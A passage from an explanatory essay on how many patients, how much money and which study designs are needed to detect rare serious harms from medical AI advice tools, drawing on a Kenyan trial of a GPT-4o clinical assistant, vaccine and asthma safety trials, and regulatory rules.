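The abstract's description of the tool as "safe" conflicts with the authors' warning that the trial was not powered to detect rare severe events. The university's press release repeats the safety claim in its first sentence. It explains that detecting modest effects on death or hospitalization could take more than 100,000 patients, but not that a modest increase in deaths would be just as hard to detect.

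The trial provides good evidence against very large harms. An excess of 1 in 290 would mean about 126 additional deaths or hospitalizations every three months at the clinics' earlier pace of 36,670 consultations with the tool over that period. If we accept the panel's judgments completely, the limit falls to about 24. Both figures are upper limits rather than estimates, but a health service would probably want a much lower limit before calling the tool safe.

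The trial's safety board, which could recommend stopping the trial, carried out an early review after the first 1,000 patients. Each group had about 500 patients, so at the background rate the board could expect only about two deaths or hospitalizations in each. At that point it could have detected a disastrous increase in harm, but not a doubling of the risk.

The evidence also comes from one version of the AI, the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The University of Birmingham announced the results more than a year later, on June 26, 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe them as a benchmark for that time, since newer models may perform differently. They expect improvement, but an updated model could also make new kinds of mistakes that this trial could not have detected.

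### Why the researchers did not extend the trial

After the safety board's first meeting, PATH hired two outside academics to work out how much larger the trial would have to be to test whether the AI reduced serious adverse events. Their simulations produced the figure of more than 100,000 patients, and the organizers decided not to extend the trial because of the logistics and resources required.

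The formula from the previous section gives similar results. With 100,000 independent patients and a background rate of 0.35%, a trial would have 80% power to detect a reduction of about 28% in death and hospitalization, or an excess of about 1 in 890 patients. Even the extended trial would therefore have been far too small to detect the running example's excess of 1 in 20,000.

Clustering would have weakened it further if the same 103 officers had treated all the patients, about 970 each. With the ρ of 0.001 estimated above for rare events, the design effect would be nearly 2, and the 100,000 patients would have provided about as much information as 52,000 independent ones.

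According to NPR, Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial and PATH's chief AI officer, says that treatment failures are too rare in primary care and that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That seems high for treatment failure, because about 44,000 patients would be enough to detect a 23% reduction under the trial's own assumptions about clustering and dropouts. Mateen may have been thinking of a smaller effect, or of the rarer outcome of death and hospitalization. For that outcome, 139,000 independent patients would give 80% power to detect a reduction of about 24%.

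## What a large enough study costs in money and time

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what an extended Kenyan trial, or any other outcome study, would cost:

total cost = fixed cost + number of patients × cost per patient

The fixed cost covers work that a study needs whatever its size, such as writing the protocol, getting ethics approval, building a database and analyzing the results. The cost per patient has five main parts, which the table illustrates with details from Agweyu and colleagues.

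| Part | Work in the Kenyan trial | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Assistants screened 17,626 people to enroll 9,691 | People screened |
| Consent | An assistant obtained written consent before each consultation | People asked |
| Follow-up | Two phone calls per patient, with daily retries | Patients enrolled |
| Adjudication | Two physicians judged each reported problem, and sometimes a third | Problems reported |
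| Monitoring | Monitors checked the data, and investigators reported serious events within 48 hours | Clinics, patients and serious events |

*The time is now*, an article on trials during pandemics, calls the cost of screening, enrollment, data collection and finding events the main obstacle to traditional trials. Reviewing the events is cheap by comparison when they are rare. Assuming 5% of patients report a problem and each review costs $40, reviews add only $2 per patient. But researchers have to call every patient, because they don't know in advance who has had a problem.

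The AI itself costs almost nothing. NPR reports that AI Consult's advice costs 4 cents per patient. In a trial with 125,000 patients, half of them treated with the tool, the AI would cost $2,500.

### Published costs per patient

Conventional drug trials cost far more than a medical AI study is likely to. Healthcare Economist, a blog, summarizes Moore and colleagues' estimates for 225 trials behind 101 new drugs. The median cost per patient was $41,413, and the middle half of the trials fell between about $30,000 and $75,000. These figures come from software that estimates trial costs, not from the companies' accounts.

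An earlier analysis, reported by AJMC, found nearly the same cost per patient and a median cost of $3,562 per visit, which suggests that a typical patient made about a dozen visits. The Kenyan patients made one visit, which they would have made anyway, and then answered two phone calls.

Trials that rely on existing medical records are closer to what an AI study would need. *Current use and costs of electronic health records for clinical trial research* found costs of $44 to $2,000 per patient in 17 such trials. *Avoiding Routine Oxygen Therapy in Patients With Myocardial Infarction Saves Significant Expenditure* gives similarly low total costs for two Swedish heart attack trials that used national registries. TASTE, which tested removing the clot by suction, cost about $400,000 for roughly 7,200 patients, or about $55 per patient. DETO2X, which tested oxygen, cost about $800,000 for roughly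 6,600 patients, or about $120 per patient.

The Gates Foundation paid for the Kenyan trial through grant INV-068056. Agweyu and colleagues don't give the amount, but the foundation's other grants for similar work vary widely. *Ecole Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne* (Gates Foundation, 2024) records $6.1 million over 35 months to evaluate clinical decision support by language models in five African countries. *eHealth Africa* (Gates Foundation, 2024) records $220,123 over nine months for a study in Nigerian primary care. Neither record includes the number of patients, so we can't calculate a cost per patient.

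### Three budgets

The table shows what three studies would cost with a fixed cost of $1 million and a cost per patient of $100, $2,000 (the upper end for trials that use medical records), or roughly the median for drug trials. At the Kenyan background rate, 125,000 patients are enough to detect 1 additional serious harm per 1,000 consultations, and 11 million are enough to detect 1 per 10,000.

| Patients | At $100 each | At $2,000 each | At $41,000 each |
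|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2 million | $21 million | $411 million |
| 125,000 | $13.5 million | $251 million | $5.1 billion |
| 11 million | $1.1 billion | $22 billion | $451 billion |

At $100 per patient, the fixed cost is half the budget of the smallest study and less than 0.1% of the budget of the largest. In practice, the fixed cost would grow somewhat with the size of the study, but whether a very large study is affordable would still depend on the cost per patient.

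*The clinically-integrated randomized trial* argues that adding a patient to a trial can cost almost nothing once the database exists, because in its proposed design trial patients have the same follow-up and paperwork as everyone else. If the cost per patient fell to $1, the study of 11 million patients would cost about $12 million. However, the researchers would learn only about harms that the clinics record anyway.

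Current funding is enough for the smaller studies. Wellcome, a British health research foundation, announced a $60 million fund with the Gates and Novo Nordisk foundations to evaluate health AI. At $100 per patient, that would pay for four studies of 125,000 patients each and leave only $6 million for other research.

No single grant from the fund would pay for any of them. EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026), the fund's first call, offers up to $3 million for studies of a tool's effects on health. After the fixed cost, that leaves $2 million, enough for 20,000 patients. The limit is $1 million for early studies of how a tool works in practice, including its safety. Even with no fixed cost, that would cover 10,000 patients. If none of them suffered a recognizable injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,300.

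The funding call also excludes tools that advise patients directly, so someone else would have to pay for research on them. A missed emergency may be most dangerous with those tools, because no clinician sees the patient. The companies that sell the tools are the obvious funders, but the study might hurt their sales.

### How long enrollment takes

The Kenyan trial enrolled about 800 patients a week at 16 clinics, or 50 per clinic.

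| Patients | Time to enroll at 800 a week | Clinics needed to enroll them in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 months | 2 |
| 125,000 | 3 years | 24 |
| 11 million | 264 years | 2,100 |

A medium-sized network of clinics could run a study of 125,000 patients. A study of 11 million would need the cooperation of a national health system, and every participating clinic would have to install the same AI tool.

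Enrollment was also the quickest part of the Kenyan trial. It took 12 weeks, but the results appeared more than 11 months after the last patient enrolled. PATH had expected them by the end of 2025, and the researchers submitted their paper on December 16. The journal accepted it on June 2, 2026, so peer review took about half of that time. When PATH announced the trial, Bilal Mateen said it would show that rigorous research can keep up with the technology industry. The researchers worked quickly by the standards of clinical trials, but OpenAI released a successor to GPT-4o in August 2025, before they had submitted the paper.

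### When the tested model has been replaced

An AI company may change its model several times during a ten-year study, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same, and the researchers may have no say in the changes. GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers, so a clinic can't keep using an old version after the company withdraws it. Even in the short Kenyan trial, it is slightly unclear which version was used. Agweyu and colleagues name the May 2025 release, but the first patients enrolled in April, so either the model changed in the first weeks or the date is imprecise.

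Researchers who plan a three-year trial can try to keep one version throughout, but their result may then apply to a product that nobody uses anymore. If they accept updates, the result is an average over several versions. Suppose the 62,500 patients in the AI group are split evenly among six versions. If one version causes 1 serious harm in 1,000 consultations and the others cause none, the average is 1 in 6,000. There would be about 10 additional events instead of the 62 the trial was designed to detect, and it would probably miss them.

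Researchers can still learn something about a new version from an old result if they know how the advice has changed. They can run both versions on stored consultations and look for emergencies that the old version caught and the new one misses. In the running example, half the patients follow the advice and one in ten of those is seriously harmed, so 5% of missed emergencies lead to serious harm. If the new version missed one more emergency per 1,000 consultations, it would cause one additional serious harm per 20,000 consultations.

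By the rule of three, finding no newly missed emergencies in 3,000 stored consultations would rule out an increase larger than that, whereas a new trial would need millions of patients. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release records from 2,000 consultations with the patients' outcomes, which would be enough to rule out an increase of more than about 1 in 13,000.

The method relies on the assumed 5%, and it works only if the stored text would have been the same with the new version. That second assumption is reasonable for a tool that reads a clinician's notes but less so for a chatbot, because a new version may ask different questions and get different answers from the patient. Researchers also need a reliable result for the old version, since comparing two versions shows only the change in risk.

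Regulators generally accept this kind of reasoning. In the United States, the maker of a medical device must submit a change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for review if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule covers software that the FDA regulates as a medical device. A developer can also ask the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the developer will test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission for each. Neither route automatically requires another study of patients' outcomes.

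In Kenya, the medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope.

### Three studies built for uncommon harms

Rotavirus vaccines are a good precedent because researchers knew which rare harm to look for. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in infants. The first US vaccine, RotaShield, went on sale in 1998, and its maker withdrew it the next year because it caused intussusception, a bowel obstruction, in about 1 in 10,000 infants. Intussusception had also been more common among vaccinated infants in the earlier trials, with 5 cases among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and 1 among about 4,600 others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

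Merck therefore tested its own vaccine, RotaTeq, in a much larger trial, which began in 2001 and published its results in January 2006. It included about 68,000 infants in 11 countries, half of whom got a placebo. Within 42 days of a dose, 6 infants in the vaccine group and 5 in the placebo group had intussusception. None of the 6 cases followed the first dose, which had been the most dangerous one with RotaShield. The study was feasible because the harm was easy to recognize, normally rare, and likely to occur within weeks if the vaccine caused it. Merck paid for the trial and had a strong reason to, since RotaShield had just left the market over this harm.

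Even this trial was too small to settle the question. After rotavirus vaccines had been in use for years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that they cause one case in every 20,000 to 100,000 US infants. At the higher rate, the trial's 34,000 vaccinated infants would have had fewer than two additional cases, too few to distinguish from chance.

In 2011 the FDA ordered four manufacturers to conduct the asthma trials described earlier at their own expense. Three of the companies each enrolled about 11,700 adults and adolescents and treated them for 26 weeks. The fourth stopped its trial early because it had taken its drug off the US market. The companies used similar protocols and a shared committee to judge the events, so researchers could pool the data. The first results came out in 2016 and the combined analysis in 2018.

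Each trial aimed to rule out a doubling of the risk of a serious asthma event. If the drug doesn't change that risk, a trial needs about 87 events to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling. Nearly all the events were hospitalizations. The pooled trials recorded only four asthma deaths or intubations in 36,010 patients, and at that rate it would have taken nearly 800,000 patients to record 87.

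MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, was the largest of the three studies and the only one that tested AI. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, or about 1,200 a week, which is not much faster than the Kenyan trial. The researchers then had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear. They counted 82 with AI and 93 without, and published the result in January 2026. By then, the maker of the AI system had released newer versions.

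The women in the study were already coming for screening, and Sweden's health records showed who was later diagnosed with cancer. Swedish public funds and the Swedish Cancer Society paid for the research. The AI reduced the radiologists' work by 44%, because most images needed one reader instead of two, so the health service had a financial reason to want the study done. A chatbot company has no comparable appointments or records, and its users may live anywhere.

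### The ethics of exposing patients

If an AI harms patients, a study that detects the harm does so partly by letting it happen. The number of people injured in the AI group is the size of that group multiplied by the excess rate. With the Kenyan background rate and 80% power, this gives:

| Excess rate of serious harm | Patients in the AI group | Patients the AI seriously harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 62,500 | 62 |
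| 1 in 10,000 | 5.5 million | 550 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22 million | 1,100 |

The rarer the harm, the more people are injured before a study can detect it. Halving the excess rate means the study needs about four times as many patients, so the advice harms about twice as many people.

Whether the researchers are responsible for these injuries depends on what would have happened without the study. If millions of people already use the AI, following some of them adds no risk, and assigning others to a group without the AI may protect them. If a clinic adopts the AI only for the trial, the trial exposes every patient in the AI group to that risk.

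Researchers can justify assigning treatments at random only if they don't know which is better. *The clinically-integrated randomized trial* requires the doctor to be uncertain which treatment is best for each patient enrolled. A developer that knows its AI misses 10% of emergencies may meet this condition if the patients have no other source of care, but not if they would otherwise call a nurse who misses fewer. The developer should also correct the known errors first, rather than enroll patients to find out how many of them the errors injure.

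A safety board can limit harm to patients by reviewing the data during the study. In the RotaTeq trial, the board checked after each confirmed case whether to stop. This works well when the effect is large. If an AI seriously harmed 1 patient in 100, a trial could detect it with about 1,300 patients per group and 13 injuries, or slightly more if the board reviews the data repeatedly. For an excess of 1 in 10,000, stopping early would protect few people, because the evidence becomes convincing only after millions of patients.

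Researchers also have to protect the patients in the study. Suppose a physician reads every chat and catches 90% of the missed emergencies. The rate of serious harm in the running example then falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000, which is even harder to measure. Removing the physician so that more injuries occur would be indefensible. The researchers can instead count the missed emergencies that the physician corrects, but they have to estimate how many of those patients would have been injured.

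## Outcome designs that need fewer recruited patients

The figures so far assume that researchers recruit ordinary patients and contact each of them afterwards. If they choose the patients or the events more carefully, they may need only a tenth as many people, or spend far less on each person, but the result depends on additional assumptions, some of which are hard to check.

### Recruiting where emergencies are common

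In the running example, emergencies make up 1% of consultations. Suppose researchers recruit instead in an urgent care clinic where they make up 10%, and the other three values stay the same:

10% × 10% × 50% × 10% = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000

A 95% chance of seeing at least one recognizable case now takes 6,000 patients instead of 60,000. Researchers call this enrichment.

In a comparison of two groups, the reduction in sample size depends on the background rate of deaths and hospitalizations. If that rate stayed at 0.35%, the study would need about 235,000 patients per group instead of 22 million, because the excess is ten times as large and the required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to its square. But a clinic with more emergencies also sends more patients to the hospital. If the background rate also rises tenfold, the study needs about 2.1 million patients per group.

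Dizziness is a good candidate for enrichment because it is common and occasionally caused by a stroke. *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness* reports that 3.2% to 5.5% of acute cases are strokes. Kerber, Sangha and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative Incidence of Stroke Disability and Mortality Following Emergency Department Discharge*, describe a subgroup in which the share is about 10%. These patients have new dizziness with no obvious medical cause, a negative bedside test for a common inner ear disorder, and either abnormal eye movements or new trouble with balance. Enrichment reduces the amount of follow-up but adds screening, because a clinician has to examine people to identify this subgroup.

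To apply the result to ordinary consultations, researchers have to assume that the AI misses the same share of emergencies there as at an urgent care clinic. That may be wrong, because emergencies at the clinic tend to be more obvious. If the AI misses 5% of those but 20% of the vaguer ones that people describe at home, the estimate for home users will be four times too low.

Enrichment also makes false alarms look rarer. Kerber and colleagues consider a test that clears 90% of people without a stroke. In the 10% subgroup, it gives about one false alarm for each stroke it finds. Among all patients sent home with dizziness, it would give about 250 for each disabling or fatal stroke. An AI that sends too many people to the hospital could therefore do well in an enriched study and still overwhelm emergency departments.

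### Finding the outcomes in existing records

Researchers can look patients up in hospital, insurance and death records instead of phoning them. The study needs just as many patients, but the cost per patient may fall from thousands of dollars to a hundred or less.

Kerber and colleagues followed 77,315 people in this way after emergency departments sent them home with dizziness. All belonged to Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, which both insures and treats its members. The researchers searched Kaiser's medical records, its insurance claims for care elsewhere, and a national index of deaths.

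In the study, 94 hospital admissions for stroke occurred within 30 days, and 33 of them ended in death or disability. Patients counted as disabled if the hospital discharged them to a care facility or hospice instead of home. A hospital that checked only its own records would have missed 20 of the 94 admissions, including 11 of the 33 that ended in death or disability, because these appeared only in the outside claims.

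Misdiagnosed patients may be especially likely to seek later care at a different hospital. *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)* (Liberman and Newman-Toker, 2018) cites a study in which 37% of patients with a missed brain hemorrhage later went to a different hospital. The figure was 25% among emergency patients in general who returned for care.

Diagnosis codes miss some events too. If they identify 82% of strokes, near the low end of what validation studies find, and a fifth of patients go to hospitals outside the data, the study records about 65% of strokes. A study that needed 60,000 patients with perfect records would then need about 93,000. That is affordable if each patient costs little, but the study must also miss the same share of strokes in both groups. If people who consult an AI are more likely to change hospitals, more of their strokes will go unrecorded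 and the AI will look safer than it is.

### A stroke within 30 days of a visit for dizziness

Records are most useful when researchers know which event to look for. Liberman and Newman-Toker propose pairing a symptom with a dangerous disease that doctors can mistake for something harmless. Dizziness usually comes from the inner ear or a general medical problem, but a minor stroke can also cause it, and the risk of a major stroke is then high for about a month. If patients sent home with a diagnosis of harmless dizziness have more strokes than usual in the following weeks, doctors probably missed some minor strokes.

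Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Dizzy Stroke ED Specs* turns this into a measure for hospitals:

1. List the patients whom the emergency department sent home with harmless dizziness over three years.
2. Count those admitted to any hospital for a stroke within 30 days.
3. Count strokes from day 91 to day 360 and divide by nine, which gives the background rate for 30 days.
4. Subtract the background rate and report the excess per 10,000 visits.

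The same patients provide both rates, so researchers don't have to recruit a comparison group. They can also check whether an unrelated disease shows the same early peak. After 56,746 visits in one health system, strokes peaked in the first weeks but heart attacks did not, so poor general health is unlikely to explain the early strokes.

The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3614* reports results for 383,017 Medicare patients at 967 emergency departments from 2015 to 2017. The average hospital had 17.7 excess stroke admissions per 10,000 visits, or about 1 in 565. Hospitals' scores ranged from −29 to 165, and a quarter were below −7. The true number of missed strokes can't be negative, so much of this variation is chance. The measure was unreliable for hospitals with fewer than 250 such visits in three years. Reviewers questioned whether strokes after day 91 are unrelated to the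 original misdiagnosis.

A committee at the forum declined to recommend the measure in 2021. *Comments Received Spring 2021 Cycle* includes a plea to reconsider from a patient left disabled by a misdiagnosis. A later committee recommended a revised version, according to the Vestibular Disorders Association's *Support outcome measures that reduce misdiagnosis of dizziness and stroke*.

Relias Media's *Isolated Dizziness and Vertigo Are Rarely Caused by Stroke* describes 41,794 patients in Ontario sent home with an inner ear diagnosis, 76 of whom had a stroke. Their 30-day stroke risk was 9.3 times that of patients with kidney stone pain, so about 11% of the strokes in those 30 days would probably have happened anyway. In Relias Media's *SPADE Method Quantifies Potential Harm of Misdiagnosis*, 26 of 4,549 patients sent home with confusion or fluid and electrolyte disorders were hospitalized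 with sepsis within 30 days.

Researchers can also start with patients who have the dangerous disease and look back at their earlier visits. Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, linked records from nine US states to find stroke patients whom an emergency department had recently sent home. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* did this for Medicare patients with several emergency conditions. An emergency department had sent 4.5% of them home in the nine days before admission. After the researchers subtracted the visits that similar people make in any nine days, 3.2% remained. The rate was 2.1% for bleeding in the brain and 15.6% for spinal abscess.

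Kerber and colleagues object that looking back from known strokes exaggerates the problem. The estimate that emergency departments miss 40% of strokes in dizzy patients starts from people who had a stroke. Of all the dizzy patients whom Kaiser's emergency departments sent home, only about 1 in 2,500 had a disabling or fatal stroke within a month. Both figures can be right, because the first is the share of strokes missed and the second is the rate of harm per visit, which determines how many patients a study needs.

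They also think that many of the 94 strokes had not been missed. Strokes that cause dizziness usually occur in the cerebellum or brainstem, but more than half of these were elsewhere. Diabetes or high blood pressure could have caused harmless dizziness first and a separate stroke later. Subtracting a background rate removes some of these cases, but not those in which the dizziness signaled a temporary rise in stroke risk.

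Researchers could compare dizzy patients advised by an AI with similar patients advised by a nurse. If 12 per 10,000 normally have a stroke within 30 days and the AI doubles that rate, about 19,600 patients per group are enough to detect the increase. Disabling and fatal strokes are rarer, and Kerber and colleagues calculate that even an intervention that halved them would take more than 200,000 visits to test.

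The method also counts only errors that end in a hospital admission. Fewer than 20% of people with a minor stroke or a warning episode have a major stroke within 90 days, so there are at least five missed diagnoses for each one the study counts. Each pair covers one disease, so researchers would need separate pairs for heart attack, sepsis and appendicitis. The method would not detect a methotrexate overdose.

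### Starting from the injured patients

If a harm is rare, researchers can look for people in the whole population who have already suffered it. In a case-control study, they identify these patients (the cases) and similar patients without the harm (the controls), then compare how many in each group had consulted an AI.

For example, the cases could be patients whose appendix had ruptured before they reached the hospital, and the controls patients with appendicitis who arrived in time. Suppose 30% of the controls had asked an AI about their pain. If AI advice doubles the odds of a rupture, about 46% of the cases will have done so:

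n per group = 7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.46 × 0.54) / (0.46 − 0.30)² ≈ 138

Researchers would need 138 cases and 138 controls for 80% power (calculated with the unrounded 46.15%). If the harm normally follows 1 in 20,000 consultations and AI advice doubles that, a study that followed two groups would need about 470,000 patients in each. It would still take about 2.1 million consultations to produce the 138 injuries, but the researchers would have to collect data on only 276 people.

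Case-control studies reduce the required sample size most when AI advice multiplies the risk of a specific injury. The AI in the running example raises the odds of dying or going to the hospital for any reason by only 1.4%, so a study that counted all such patients as cases would need about 370,000 cases and as many controls.

The design also depends on knowing who used an AI, which hospitals rarely record. If half the users in both groups don't report it, the apparent odds ratio falls from 2 to 1.7, and the study needs about 370 patients per group. Uneven reporting is worse, and it can arise because injured patients have a reason to search their chat history, while people who recovered may have forgotten the conversation. If 30% of both groups used an AI, and all the injured users but only 70% of those who recovered report it, the apparent odds ratio will be 1.6 even if the AI had no effect.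 Researchers can reduce this error by asking everyone for a copy of the conversation, though patients who died can't provide one.

Confounding is another problem. People may turn to a chatbot because they have no doctor or insurance, and such people tend to reach the hospital late anyway. Researchers can match cases and controls on insurance, distance from the hospital and the time of day the pain began, but they can't match on unmeasured traits such as a reluctance to see doctors.

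Even a well-run case-control study estimates an odds ratio, not a rate of injury. To work out how many patients the AI injures, researchers also need to know how many people used it and how often the injury happens in the population.

### Watching for harm after release

Vaccine safety researchers keep tracking harms after a vaccine is on sale. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink links vaccination and medical records from several health organizations so that researchers can check for chosen harms every week. It helped show that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox causes about one extra fever seizure for every 2,300 to 2,600 young children vaccinated, compared with separate injections.

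Researchers who check the data repeatedly need a stricter threshold, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. If an AI changes nothing and researchers test at the usual 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 evenly spaced checks and about 32% after 50, which is roughly a year of weekly checks.

One solution is to compare two explanations of the data. Take the narrow endpoint with a background rate of 1 in 100,000, which the AI in the running example would raise to 6 in 100,000. At each look, researchers calculate how many times more probable the data are at the higher rate:

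likelihood ratio = 6^k × e^−5m

Here k is the number of cases so far and m is the number expected without the AI. They raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. If the AI is harmless, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often they check. Three cases in the first 47,000 consultations would be enough to raise an alarm. Vaccine researchers have used a variant that doesn't require choosing the higher rate beforehand.

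The table gives the average result for an AI that causes 1 serious harm in 20,000 consultations.

| Event counted | Background rate | Consultations before the alarm | Patients the AI has harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow endpoint | 1 in 100,000 | 63,000 | 3 |
| Death or hospitalization | 0.35% | 8.4 million | 420 |

The Kenyan clinics would reach 63,000 consultations in about five months. At the 7.6 million daily consultations assumed earlier, ChatGPT would reach 8.4 million in just over a day. But hospital records take time to arrive, and if the delay were a month, the AI in the example would harm more than 11,000 additional people before anyone saw the data.

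These figures also assume that researchers know the background rate exactly. With the broad endpoint, the alarm has to respond to a rise from 0.35% to 0.355%, and a bad flu season could easily cause a larger one. Researchers could follow a comparison group at the same time to correct for this, but chance variation in that group would delay the alarm.

### Recruiting only where the advice changes

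When a developer replaces a model, many patients get the same recommendation from the old version and the new one. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trial design called BRIDGE that reuses results from these patients. It is meant for models that flag high-risk people for an additional test or treatment.

The researchers run the new model on the data from the old model's trial. If both models flag a patient, they reuse that patient's result. They recruit new patients mainly from those whom only the new model flags. If the two trials have the same design and size, and the models flag equally many people, the number of new patients is:

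new patients = N × (1 − overlap)

N is the size of a trial that reuses no earlier data, and the overlap is the share of patients flagged by the new model whom the old model also flagged.

Nercessian and colleagues simulated a trial of Mirai, an AI that estimates breast cancer risk from mammograms. High-risk women would get either an extra MRI scan or standard screening. A conventional trial would need 20,392 women. An older model had flagged 46.6% of the women whom Mirai flagged, so a BRIDGE trial could reuse 9,503 results and recruit 10,889 women. At $1,500 per scan, this would save about $2.9 million. In their other model comparisons, the overlap ranged from 2.5% to 64.8% and was lowest when the two models were trained to predict different things.

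Reuse is valid only if the old patients would have had the same results in the new trial. Both trials must therefore recruit similar people, measure outcomes in the same way and use the same treatment, and clinicians must follow both models equally. Nercessian and colleagues explain that reuse can fail if more high-risk women now take a drug that prevents breast cancer, because fewer of them will develop the disease than in the old trial.

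The design has a more serious gap for missed emergencies. The version that the paper works out in detail studies the patients whom the new model flags. It leaves out patients whom only the old model flagged, and in a triage system these would include the emergencies that an update has started to miss. According to the paper, data reuse can also support a comparison of the two models across the whole population, which would include these patients.

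A helpline could use the same idea to compare an AI with its nurses. Both would assess every caller, and only callers they disagreed about would enter the trial. If they disagree on 10% of callers, an overall excess of 1 harm in 20,000 becomes 1 in 2,000 within that group. But if the nurse wants to send an ambulance and the AI advises waiting, researchers would have to follow the nurse's advice, so they could count the AI's errors but not the injuries those errors would have caused.

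### Why consumer chatbots are harder to monitor

Most of these designs require a link between the advice and the patient's later health. AI Consult's developers have that link because the tool works inside the clinic's records. A chatbot company usually lacks it because the patient's outcome is recorded at a hospital that has no record of the conversation.

Users can create the link themselves, since ChatGPT Health lets people in the United States connect their medical records. If 1% of the 7.6 million daily consultations came from users who had connected their records and agreed to research, OpenAI could follow 76,000 consultations a day, more than the 60,000 in the running example. These users probably have more illness and better access to care than others, and the chatbot may give them better advice because it can read their records. The result would not apply to everyone, but it would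 be far better than the evidence that exists now.

Without such a link, researchers depend on people to report harm. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that early studies of diagnostic error relied on malpractice claims and hospital quality reviews, which tend to contain the more harmful cases. A case report can show that a harm is possible. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and became psychotic from bromide poisoning. They never saw his conversation. They recognized the poisoning because it is so unusual, but missed emergencies rarely stand out like this.

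Voluntary reports can't give a rate of harm, since nobody knows what share of harms people report or how many consultations led to those harms. If a regulator receives 50 reports about a chatbot in a year, the actual number of harms could be 100 (if people report half of them) or 50,000 (if they report 1 in 1,000). A rise in reports may also reflect a news story or more users. The company could at least remove one of the two unknowns by publishing the number of health consultations.

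### What regulators require in 2026

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device must generally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. For some devices, the FDA can also order a study after release under Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* says the agency has acknowledged that its authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand this work much. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, but the request does not require anyone to measure it.

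Paragon, a think tank, proposes that manufacturers periodically rerun the tests they used for approval, and that health systems pool their results for each device in a voluntary shared registry. The registry could help detect rare harms, because one hospital may never see a harm that appears several times across a hundred hospitals. But the proposal focuses on devices that give different outputs for identical inputs, so an AI that misses the same emergency every time might not receive the extra monitoring.

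The European Union's medical device rules require manufacturers to collect data on a device throughout its life. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. For all but the lowest-risk class, they must also write regular safety reports that estimate how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often. Researchers need these figures to turn incident counts into a rate. Great Britain has had similar rules since June 2025. Its regulator, the MHRA, has also set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in health care.

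None of these rules sets a minimum number of patients to follow or a rate of harm that monitoring must be able to detect. They also apply only to medical devices, and whether a product counts as one depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer states. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

The EU's AI Act applies somewhat more broadly. Its monitoring duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, had not taken effect by October 2026. But developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to track and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. This reporting duty could cover a chatbot that isn't a medical device, if the developer finds out what happened to the patient.

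## Reviewing the advice instead of following the patient

Even if a chatbot company never learns what happened to its users, it has the text of every answer. Clinicians can read a random sample of those answers and count the harmful ones without contacting patients or waiting for hospital records. Harmful answers are also much more common than serious harm. In the running example, the AI misses an emergency in 1 in 1,000 consultations, but only 1 in 20,000 consultations ends in serious harm.

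Clinicians who read 3,000 consultations therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed emergency, whereas researchers would have to follow 60,000 patients for the same chance of seeing at least one injury. The gap is wider for dangerous doses. The AI recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 2,000 consultations, and one in 80,000 ends in an injury, so a 95% chance of finding a case requires reviewing 6,000 consultations or following 240,000 patients.

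Reviewing advice also costs less than following patients. At the $40 per review assumed earlier, 3,000 reviews cost $120,000. Following 60,000 patients at $100 each costs $6 million before any fixed costs.

If the reviewers find no harmful advice in 3,000 consultations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful advice. To get an upper bound on the rate of serious injury, researchers have to multiply this by the share of harmful answers that seriously harm someone. In the example this share is 5%, which gives 1 in 20,000, but the 5% is the product of two assumed values. With the high values from the earlier table (81% of patients follow the advice and 20% of delays cause serious harm), the bound rises to about 1 in 6,200.

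### Reviewers who miss harm or see it where there is none

The figure of 3,000 assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful answer. If they recognize 70% of them (a sensitivity of 70%), it takes about 4,300 reviews to have a 95% chance of catching at least one missed emergency.

Reviewers also flag some safe answers. Suppose they flag 1% of safe answers. In 100,000 consultations, they would correctly flag 70 of the 100 harmful answers and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 6.5% of their flags would be correct.

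A developer who reported the share of flagged answers as the rate of harmful advice would put it at 1.07%, more than ten times the true rate. If a new version of the AI gave harmful advice twice as often, the share of flagged answers would rise only from 1.07% to 1.14%. Detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 360,000 reviews of each version, compared with about 23,500 if reviewers made no errors.

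Adding a second reader can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, and which one falls depends on how the developer combines the two opinions. The table assumes that each reader catches 70% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and that readers make mistakes independently.

| Who must flag the answer | Harmful answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | Flags that are real | Consultations for a 95% chance of catching one |
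|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 1% | 6.5% | 4,300 |
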